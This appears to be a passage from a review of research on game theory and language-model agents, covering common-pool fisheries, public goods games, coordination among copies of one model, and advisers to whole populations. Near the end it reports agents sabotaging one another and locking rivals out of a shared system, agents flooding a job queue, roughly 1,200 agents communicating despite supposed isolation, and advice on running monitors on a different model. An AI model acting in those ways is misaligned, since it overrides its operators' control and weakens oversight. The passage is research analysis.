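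Forty runs per pairing are too few for the general guarantee to be useful, because it would cap the gain from switching at about 0.21, nearly twice the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. But Luo and colleagues report margins of error of only about 0.01, and agents outside the mixed equilibrium earn about 0.05 less against it than the agents in it do. Sampling error is therefore a smaller concern than the choice of the six agents.

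### Strategies that nobody entered

An empirical game contains no information about agents that nobody entered, and the 2ε guarantee covers only switches between agents in the table. For example, Luo and colleagues built a separate table for UCB learners, which choose prices by optimistic estimates of profit. The equilibrium among UCB learners was more collusive than the one among Q-learners. But when the researchers added one outsider, the fast Q-learner with random starting values, it made up 48% of the mixed equilibrium, even though it had been a poor choice in the Q-learning table.

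Adding more strategies to the table doesn't always reduce what a player could gain by switching to a strategy outside it. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with four strategies. When the table contains only strategy 1, a player can gain 3 by switching to a strategy outside the table. The possible gain rises to 4 when the analyst adds strategy 2 and to 5 after strategy 3. It falls to 0 only when the analyst adds strategy 4.

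The usual remedy is to search for the missing strategies systematically, using a procedure called double oracle. The analyst finds an equilibrium of the current table, then looks for each player's best reply to it among all possible strategies, not only those in the table. If a reply earns the player more than the equilibrium strategy does, the analyst adds it to the table, plays the new pairings and repeats the process. In the four-strategy game, the best reply to strategy 1 is strategy 4, so double oracle finds the true equilibrium in one step. A widely used extension, policy-space response oracles, trains each reply by reinforcement learning.

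If the game is finite and every best reply is exact, the search ends in an equilibrium of the full game. Trained replies don't guarantee this, because training can miss profitable strategies, as it did for the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined. The search may therefore stop because the training method failed to find a better strategy, even though one exists.

Luo and colleagues calculated best replies to their trained policies, but used them only to sort the policies into types and did not add them to the table. Those replies also assume a rival that has stopped learning, whereas most agents in the table kept adapting. Finding best replies is harder still with language models, since every change to the prompt, the history or the model creates another possible strategy. The six agents in their final table came from 24 combinations of two models, four histories and three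 kinds of advice, and a competing shop could easily use a prompt outside those combinations.

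## Agents that draw on a common stock

When agents share a fishery, a water supply or a computing budget, which economists call a common-pool resource, what they take now changes how much is left to take later. By contrast, two shops that fight a price war today will usually face the same customers and costs tomorrow. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests language models on common-pool problems, and much of the later work builds on it.

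### A lake that holds 100 tons

In GovSim's main scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and all five then see who took what and discuss it in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses and nobody catches anything again. A run lasts at most 12 months.

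Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and the fish they leave each month double by the next. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the group can do the same every month. If one agent takes 20 tons instead, 40 remain, and the lake holds only 80 the next month. To get back to 100, the group has to leave 50 of those 80 tons and catch 30, which is 20 less than usual. If the five share this cut equally, each gives up 4 tons. Over the two months, the agent that overfished is still 6 tons ahead, the other four have lost 4 tons each, and the group is down by 10.

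An agent gains from overfishing here only because the others help to restore the stock. If they keep catching their usual 10 tons each, they take 40 of the 80 tons. The remaining 40 grow back to 80, so the stock holds steady only if the overfisher catches nothing.

Even a selfish agent can have a reason to limit its catch. If the other four each keep to 10 tons a month, it could take the remaining 60 at once and end the fishing, or take 10 a month for as long as the game lasts. With a discount factor δ, the steady catch is worth 10/(1 − δ), which is at least 60 when δ is at least about 0.83. But an agent that expects the others to empty the lake gains nothing by leaving fish for them. As in the stag hunt, the outcome depends partly on what the agents expect of one another.

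### Which groups kept the lake alive

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in the fishery and five times in each of two equivalent scenarios, one about sheep on a pasture and the other about factories on a river. GPT-4o kept the stock going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main comparison never did. Most of them used up the stock in the first month, before the agents could talk.

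Agents may exhaust the stock out of greed, but they may also fail to work out how much they can safely take. When the researchers asked single agents to choose a sustainable catch, no model did so more than 30% of the time, and models' scores on this test correlated strongly with how long their groups survived. Survival rose by four months on average when each agent's memory included a warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues describe this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody does that?" kind. But the warning also included the sustainable limit, so some of the improvement may have come from agents not having to calculate it.

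The more successful models overused the stock by 22% more when they could not discuss it with each other. But the agreements they reached through discussion were fragile. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the groups survived in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, and the average catch fell by almost half.

Later models have done better on the original test. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario, and GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 survived every run. DeepSeek-V3 agents caught 119 tons each out of a sustainable 120, but GPT-4o agents caught only 71, so a group can preserve the fish stock and still leave much of the sustainable catch unused. Five GPT-4o mini agents emptied the lake in the first month by taking 20 tons each. Identical agents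 can easily make the same mistake at the same time, a problem the next section discusses.

Mixed groups did better when few members overfished. When one GPT-4o mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it cut its catch after the first discussion, and the group survived every run. In one conversation it admitted taking 20 tons and offered to return to 10 if everyone else did the same. With two GPT-4o mini agents, the group survived one run in three, and with three or four, it never survived. But four GPT-4-turbo agents with a single GPT-4o mini agent lasted less than four months on average, so swapping one good model for another can change the outcome.

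The story also affected how the models behaved. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates had to clear away, and kept the mathematics the same. Of the 11 models they tried in both versions, three survived every run with fish, and eight survived every run with rubbish. An agent that responded only to payoffs would have behaved the same way in both versions.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harder version of the fishery. Each agent needed 7 tons a month and dropped out for good if it ran short and had no savings. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, well above the 35 that five agents need, yet only 21 of 40 runs reached the end without an agent starving. This is a stricter test than Piatti's, but it shows that managing a shared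 stock is still not easy for newer models.

### Reasoning models and the common fund

Agents in the fishery decide how much to take from a common stock, while agents in a public goods game decide how much to contribute to one. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of such a game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common fund, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With all seven agents in one group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it, so an agent does best in a single round by giving nothing. If all seven give nothing, they end with 20 tokens each, compared with 32 if they all give everything.

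Agents could also choose to join a group that allowed sanctions. Members had a separate allowance, and each token they spent from it either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains about 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18, so a small punishment from each is enough to deter free-riding. But punishers use up their own tokens, so each would prefer to leave the punishing to the others.

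Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment this one was based on. The other three models without built-in reasoning gave between 13.7 and 14.9. OpenAI's reasoning models gave less: 5.4 for o1-mini, 9.2 for o1-preview and between 9.3 and 12.6 for o3-mini. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so it adds nothing to the group's total.

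In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found a similar gap in a one-round game. Four players each chose to contribute everything or nothing, and the software doubled the fund before dividing it. The table shows how many times each model contributed in 100 trials.

| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
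| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning leads models to calculate their own advantage, and they compare this to evidence that people who decide quickly give more. Over ten rounds, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o agents it played with by free-riding, but groups of four o1 agents averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o agents.

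The pairs in the table can differ in their training as well as their reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. When it used 15 steps, the number of trials in which it contributed fell from 96 to 33 out of 100. This is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, but GPT-4o wrote the steps, and one step in the example they describe was to "ensure self-interest", so it may have been following that instruction more than discovering where its interest lay.

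Other results don't fit a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without reasoning. For o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, though the last figure comes from a single run. *CoopEval* found in 2026 that newer models almost always defected in one-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. The only exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time. However, *CoopEval*'s prompts told the agents to maximise their own points, so models that defected may just have been following instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left the goal unstated.

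In Rehm's fishery, reasoning improved survival when fish were scarce. Perhaps reasoning mostly makes agents better at pursuing whatever goal they infer. That would account for both findings, because a selfish agent should give nothing in a one-round public goods game but can have good reason to protect the stock in a fishery. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same models both games with the same stated goal.

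### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

In a collective-risk dilemma, a group must reach a target or risk losing everything. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and had them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of 120, all the agents lost their remaining units with probability *p*.

If nobody contributes, each agent expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). If the group reaches the target through equal shares of 20, each keeps 20. These amounts are equal at *p* = 0.5. At a risk of 10%, each agent expects to keep 36 if nobody contributes, which is more than it keeps if the group reaches the target. At a risk of 90%, it expects to keep only 4 if nobody contributes.

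Agents that care about their average payoff should therefore want the group to contribute nothing when the risk is below 50% and to reach the target when it is above 50%. Even in theory, they may not manage this. Contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every risk below 100%, because one agent can't supply 120 units alone. Equal shares also become an equilibrium once the risk reaches 50%, because an agent that stopped contributing would cause the group to fail.

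The researchers had copies of five models play together at 11 levels of risk. They then repeated some games with neutral wording and a sentence telling each agent that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows how many units an agent contributed on average.

| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
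| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models gave about 20 units at every positive risk, whether it was 10% or 100%. Four models also paid when there was no risk, even though a contribution then only destroys the contributor's own money. Extreme caution could explain paying 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of ruin, but neither caution nor concern for the group explains paying at zero risk. The models seem to have worked out an equal share of the target and paid it by default.

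Stating the goal stopped most payments at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing a little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. When the researchers asked which option paid more, several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amounts. In the original human experiment, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

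Defaults can also fail by a small margin. Qwen3-235B agents usually paid 2 units for nine rounds, bringing the total to about 108, and then paid nothing in the tenth. Each saved 2 units, and the group missed its target by about 12. At 90% risk, this lowers an agent's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2. In mixed groups, one Qwen agent was often enough to make a group with five Gemini agents fail, because the Gemini agents always paid exactly their share and left no margin. Those groups succeeded in 11 of 30 games. Claude and Grok tended to overpay, so their groups could still reach the target despite the same shortfall.

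Huynh and colleagues also simulated users who copy the better-earning models. In a population of six agents, Qwen spread furthest, because agents that give less than others in their group keep more. At 90% risk, the resulting population reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, Gemini, which gives exactly an equal share, did best at moderate and high risk, because agents in failing groups could now copy agents in more successful groups.

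### Rules that make cooperation pay

If agents don't cooperate on their own, their operators can change the game. *CoopEval* compared several ways of doing this in four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game about trust and one about undercutting. It used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The third column below shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated users moved to the models that earned the most.

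| Mechanism | How it works | Gain achieved | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no history | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer record | New partner each round; the record also covers the partner's past partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, short record | New partner each round; the record covers only the partner's own games | 32% | – |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
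| Mediation | Agents may let a third party choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Agents may agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% | 100% |

The prisoner's dilemma in these tests gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − 2 = 1, and cooperating against a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each still gets 1. Cooperation now yields 2 and defection yields 1 whatever the other player does, so an agent no longer has to guess what its partner will do.

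A mediator can do almost as well by announcing that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and will defect on behalf of the one who delegates if only one does. An agent that refuses to delegate can then get a payoff of at most 1, instead of 2.

In theory, repetition and the version of reputation with the longer record can also sustain full cooperation. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms, and reputation seems to have made it hardest for the agents to guess what their partners would do. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. A record of defection is also hard to interpret, because the partner may have been punishing another agent for defecting. Giving the agents more information made the results slightly worse.

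The contracts in these tests bound every agent that accepted them, and the software made the payments. Outside such tests, someone would also have to detect violations and collect the money, which a later section discusses for markets. The possibility of sanctions isn't enough by itself to secure full contributions. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini on its medium setting always joined the group with sanctions but contributed only 11 of its 20 tokens.

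### Leaders and laws in the fishery

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to a version of GovSim with an unpredictable growth rate. Candidates proposed policies, the other agents voted, and the winner led the discussion and reported the catches. Every agent still chose its own catch in private, so the leader could only persuade. The researchers report that elected leadership raised the group's welfare score by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%.

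The elections may not explain all of the benefit. Leaders also saw accurate figures for every agent's catch, which ordinary members did not, and their prompts gave them personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive. Voters most often chose candidates whose prompts favoured the group. The benefit might therefore have come from better information, from a clear proposal before each harvest, or from the cooperative personalities that the researchers had written into the prompts.

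Rehm gave the agents more power by letting them write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. The simulation then enforced whatever the majority passed. With plenty of fish, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, the difference could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

When the lake's capacity shrank to 56 tons, laws barely helped, and only one run in 40 avoided starvation. A lake of that size can supply 28 tons a month, exactly enough for four of the five agents, so the group had to remove somebody or find food elsewhere. Agents often proposed laws to expel a member but then voted those laws down.

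A shared reserve of 100 tons and extended reasoning each raised the rate of survival without starvation to 27.5%. All 11 groups that succeeded with extended reasoning did so by expelling members, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with the reserve kept everyone. Five agents fall 7 tons short each month, so the reserve could cover the gap for 14 months, longer than the game lasts. Most groups with a reserve still failed, which suggests that they had trouble agreeing on how to use it or managing the lake in the meantime. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate to 15%, an increase that chance could explain.

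A payoff table would not have predicted how the agents voted. Rehm took one expulsion law from a run and presented it in several versions. It won 8% of votes when the preview named the agent that would have to leave at once. It won 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no victim. Most voters shown the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not missed it. In another test with scarce fish, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

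### The right total from the wrong individuals

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people to test a policy before applying it to a real community. A simulation can match the community's overall level of cooperation but misrepresent how individuals behave. Suppose that 40% of choices in a village are cooperative. Every villager might cooperate 40% of the time, or 40% of them might always cooperate while the rest never do. Excluding the least cooperative villagers would raise the rate of cooperation only in the second case.

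*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network. Each participant chose one action per round and played it against all their neighbours. The researchers tested nine open models in the same game on a regular grid of 625 agents. The models' cooperation levels differed widely, and the researchers used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the human data. Its agreement with the human average is therefore partly due to that selection.

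Like the people, Llama 4 agents cooperated less after the first rounds and then settled at a fairly steady level. On the grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and the agents 29%. Cooperation rates varied less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17 for people, so the simulation had too few very cooperative and very uncooperative players.

The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, but on the grid, Llama 4 agents that had defected in the previous round were less likely to. Placing a few committed cooperators in the network could therefore spread cooperation among people but reduce it among the agents meant to represent them.

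Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. This brought the spread closer to the human one in some conditions but didn't correct how the agents reacted to their neighbours. On a second network, where some participants had many more neighbours than others, even a crude model in which every participant decided by tossing the same biased coin was better than Llama 4 at reproducing how much people differed.

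## Many copies of one model competing for the same resource

The five GPT-4o mini agents that emptied the lake in the first month were copies of one model, and each took 20 tons. A payoff table treats every agent as a separate player that could change its choice while the others keep theirs. When the agents are copies facing the same situation, they may all change together, so most of the combinations in the table may never occur.

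### Ten agents and six places

Suppose ten agents can each use a service or stay out. Each user gets 1 if at most six agents use the service and loses 1 if seven or more do. An agent that stays out gets 0.

The group does best when exactly six agents enter, for a total payoff of 6. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that left would give up 1, and a seventh agent that entered would overload the service and lose 1. There are 210 ways to choose the six, and each is an equilibrium. There are no other equilibria in which every agent makes a fixed choice.

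Ten copies that always respond to the same prompt in the same way can't reach any of them. Either they all stay out, for a total of 0, or they all enter, for a total of −10. Better reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because if one agent works out that the service will be crowded and stays out, the other nine do the same and the service is empty.

### Randomising and shared signals

The agents can do better by randomising. If each enters with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected total is

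10*p*(1 − 2*G*),

where *G* is the chance that at least six of the other nine enter.

| Rule | Chance of overload | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| All enter | 100% | −10 |
| All stay out | 0% | 0 |
| Each enters with probability 0.4 | 5% | 3.2 |
| Each enters with probability 0.6 | 38% | 0.2 |
| Each enters with probability 0.607 | 40% | 0 |
| Six assigned agents enter | 0% | 6 |

When agents randomise independently, entering with a probability of about 0.4 is close to the best they can do, but it isn't an equilibrium. If the other nine enter with probability 0.4, an agent that always enters averages about 0.80, while one that follows the rule averages 0.32. The incentive to deviate disappears only when the probability is 0.607, where entering and staying out both yield 0 on average. Self-interested agents that randomise in equilibrium therefore gain nothing from the service, and the operator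 would have to impose the lower probability.

The draws also have to be independent. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, show that if every pair of *N* agents has correlation ρ, the variance of the number that enter is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

With ten agents, a correlation of only 0.1 between their choices nearly doubles the variance in how many enter. Suppose that each agent enters 40% of the time, but in half of all rounds all ten make the same choice. The expected total payoff falls from 3.2 to −0.4. Testing agents one by one can't reveal the problem, because each still enters 40% of the time.

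A shared signal can achieve the full 6. For example, the operator could publish the agents' names in a random order each day and let the first six enter. Each agent then expects 0.6 a day, and none gains by ignoring the list, so this is a correlated equilibrium. The signal has to distinguish between the agents. If all ten saw the same coin toss and nothing else, they would still all enter or all stay out. The operator could also avoid randomness by numbering the agents and moving the six places along by one number each day.

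However, labels alone may not be enough. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents running the same Qwen3.5 model had to take eight targets, such as coloured balls, within ten steps. The agents could not communicate, and if both chose the same target, neither got it. Two agents that draw from the same probabilities over eight targets will choose the same one at least one-eighth of the time. Their chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

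Although one agent was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower", the pair finished within ten steps in only 40.7% of trials with an ordinary reasoning prompt. Asking each agent to predict the other raised the rate to 72.7%. The rate reached 99.3% when the prompt told each agent to work out a division of the targets from what both could see, then take the share matching its label. This prompt supplied much of the solution, so the result is stronger evidence that copies can follow a method for dividing work than that they would find one themselves.

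### How often copies choose alike

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often copies of a model give the same answer to open-ended questions. They asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants were asked only for an answer, some had to match another participant's answer, and some had to give a different answer from another participant. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

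| Pair | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. The models usually understood the task, and they often wrote in their reasoning that they should give an obscure answer. But two copies that both look for an obscure answer can easily find the same one. When the researchers had the models list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time, so the models were able to differ more often than they did. Telling them they faced an identical copy reduced agreement by only 2 percentage points.

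Newer models may handle this better. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. In two-player games that reward players for choosing differently, several small open models scored below −0.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. On this scale, −1 is the worst possible result, 0 is the result of a symmetric equilibrium without communication, and 1 is the best possible result. Copies drawing from the same probabilities could hardly score as high as Luna did, so Luna's copies probably found a way to take different roles, perhaps based on which was player 1 and which was player 2. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of their team games because of the cost, so it remains unclear whether such models could divide six places among ten agents.

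### Conformity in larger groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour in groups of agents doing longer tasks. In one experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time to build a game. Eighteen of them each created a branch (a separate line of changes to the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". When another group had to make something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program, although they could have discussed their plans. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

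Another group of agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

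Similarity between copies is the obvious explanation for the branch names, since the agents had no reason to prefer that name. It explains the flooded job queue less clearly, because an agent may get more jobs accepted by asking more often, whatever the others do. A group of unrelated models might therefore have flooded the queue too. If the agents knew when the game would end, backward induction could also explain the simultaneous defection, since it gives unrelated players the same reason to defect. Repeating both experiments with a mixture of models would help separate these explanations.

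Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that this depends on their instructions and on the model's willingness to collaborate. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a monitor should run on a different model from the agents it watches, because if something in a situation causes one instance of a model to misbehave, other instances are likely to do the same.

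### Do more capable models share capacity better?

Mori and Johnson tested whether language models could avoid overloading a shared resource. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents decided whether to use a resource with room for one or two. They knew the capacity, the number of agents and how many had entered in recent rounds, but could not communicate. The agents came from several model families and many had personality prompts, such as "cautious" or "optimistic", so they were not exact copies.

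The payoffs also differed from those in the ten-agent example. An agent won 1 if it entered and the resource was not overloaded, or if it stayed out and the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it lost 1. With four agents and room for two, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided independently by tossing a fair coin, the expected rate would have been 31.25%.

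Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can produce worse results for the group, but they acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Personality prompts and methods of adding randomness also varied between runs. The prompts had a large effect. When three larger models competed for a resource with room for one, overload ranged from 25% with cautious agents to 89% with optimistic ones.

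The coin-tossing benchmark also makes both sizes of model look less rational than they were. The agents' goal was to maximise their own payoffs, not to protect the resource. An agent that enters wins if at most one of the other three enters, while an agent that stays out wins only if all three enter. If each enters independently with probability *p*, the two options are equally good when

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³.

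This gives *p* ≈ 0.65 and an overload rate of about 57%. The smaller models were therefore close to the equilibrium rate for self-interested agents that randomise, and the larger models were above it.

Some overloads happen mainly because each agent enters too often, rather than because the agents' choices are correlated. In the groups of three with overload rates of 70 to 89%, a measure of diversity based on correlations between the agents' choices was close to its maximum. Operators would need to correct the rate at which such agents enter as well as any correlation between them.

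In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource with between one and six places. Most of the agents used small, old models such as GPT-2 to predict how many would enter, and ordinary code turned each prediction into a probability of entering. Agents that randomised independently overloaded the resource least when it had three places or fewer, but a mixture of models that learned from their results did better when it had four or more.

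Johnson therefore recommends identical, cheap software for electric cars that share very few charging stations. But the randomisers in this comparison were a mathematical baseline, where each agent's probability of entering was the capacity divided by the number of agents. Identical agents that learned from their results did worst when capacity was scarce. The recommendation makes sense only if each car randomises independently and at a suitable rate, and buying the same model for every car would not ensure either condition.

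### Who counts as the player?

Ten copies of a model could be ten players that think alike, or one player that controls ten moves. In the ten-agent example, a single player seeking the highest total would send in six agents and keep four out. Copies that answer separate prompts may all enter, even if each would prefer the six-agent arrangement, so similar behaviour is not enough to make them a single player. Their instructions also matter, because copies with contradictory instructions can work against one another.

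Analysts also need to check that agents are isolated from one another before assuming that the agents choose independently. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation communicated even though they were supposed to be isolated.

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when a few models advise a whole population. Its theory treats the advisers as the players and assumes that their clients always obey. Each adviser tells its many clients what to do in separate instances of the same game, and tries to maximise the clients' combined payoff.

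In a one-shot game, advisers may not change the possible equilibria. Shaki and colleagues prove that when some advisers serve only buyers and the others serve only sellers, the advisers' equilibria produce exactly the same overall behaviour as the equilibria of the underlying game. An adviser's clients never meet one another, so the adviser has to take the other side's behaviour as given, as a single buyer or seller would. Its best advice to each client is therefore whatever is best for that client alone.

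This is no longer true if an adviser has clients on both sides. Shaki and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One adviser has 90% of the clients in each role, and the other has 10%. The large adviser's clients mostly meet one another, so it does best by telling them all to cooperate, while the small adviser tells its clients to defect.

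The large adviser's clients get 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3 on average, while the small adviser's clients get 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. Shared advice has made cooperation possible in a single round, but the large adviser's clients do worse than the small adviser's. The reverse is true in a game that rewards people for choosing with the majority.

These results assume that advisers pursue their clients' combined payoff. Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future, since developers today mostly optimise models to give useful answers to individual users. A model without this population-wide goal could still give thousands of people the same advice, but nothing would lead it to send some of them elsewhere when a road or service became crowded.

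Repeating the game allows many more outcomes, even when each adviser has clients in only one role. Shaki and colleagues prove that the folk theorem also holds approximately for patient advisers, so these advisers can sustain outcomes such as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

It is hard to work out whom to punish, because advisers can see what their clients' opponents did but not who advised them. If slightly too many clients defect, several advisers could be responsible. In the proof, the advisers take turns being under review, and the one under review occasionally changes its advice at random times that the others can't predict. If another adviser is cheating at the same time, the combined change in behaviour can be larger than the reviewed adviser could have caused alone. That clears it, and the review moves on to the next adviser. If unexpected changes are too frequent but never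 that large, the others punish the adviser under review for a fixed period.

This procedure leaves each adviser with at most a small gain from cheating. The advisers must know how many clients each of them has, or at least the probabilities of different client shares, and they must follow an elaborate plan designed for the proof. The theorem shows that long-term cooperation is possible even when the advisers are hidden, but it gives little reason to expect that today's models would arrive at such a plan by themselves.

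## Three agents given contradictory orders

In most experiments so far, researchers fixed the points or profits before the agents played. Agents doing ordinary work have instructions but no payoff table, so anyone applying game theory to them has to choose the game, often after seeing what happened. Anthropic's August 2026 study of groups of agents includes a good case for examining this problem, in which three agents received orders, at most one of which could succeed.

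### Four ways a run could end

Each run used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran an application's back end, written in Python. One copy was told to rewrite the back end in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

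With every model, the agents soon took the interference for deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another and protected their own versions more and more aggressively. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out of the system, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. The fourth group contained the runs that never settled.

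Mythos 5 ended 98% of its runs in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle, and dozens were still going after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The truce figure counts only how each run ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. An agent that has just lost its access has little bargaining power, so some truces may have resulted partly from force. The figure also doesn't show how often agents fight in ordinary use. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the researchers arranged the conflict and gave the agents the administrative powers they fought with.

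### A contest with one winner

Perhaps each agent acts only to get its own language installed. Suppose this is worth 9 points and an agent loses 1 point by fighting. If nobody fights, each language is equally likely to be installed. If any agents fight, one of them wins, each with the same chance, and an agent that holds back gets nothing.

| | Neither rival fights | One rival fights | Both rivals fight |
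|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fights | 8 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Agent holds back | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Fighting is better in every column, so it is the dominant strategy, although all three would get 3 instead of 2 if they all held back. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma, which predicts quick escalation and no voluntary withdrawal. Promises to stop should make no difference, because an agent gains by fighting whatever the others have promised. Repeated play can sometimes sustain restraint, but less easily here, since a rival without access can't retaliate.

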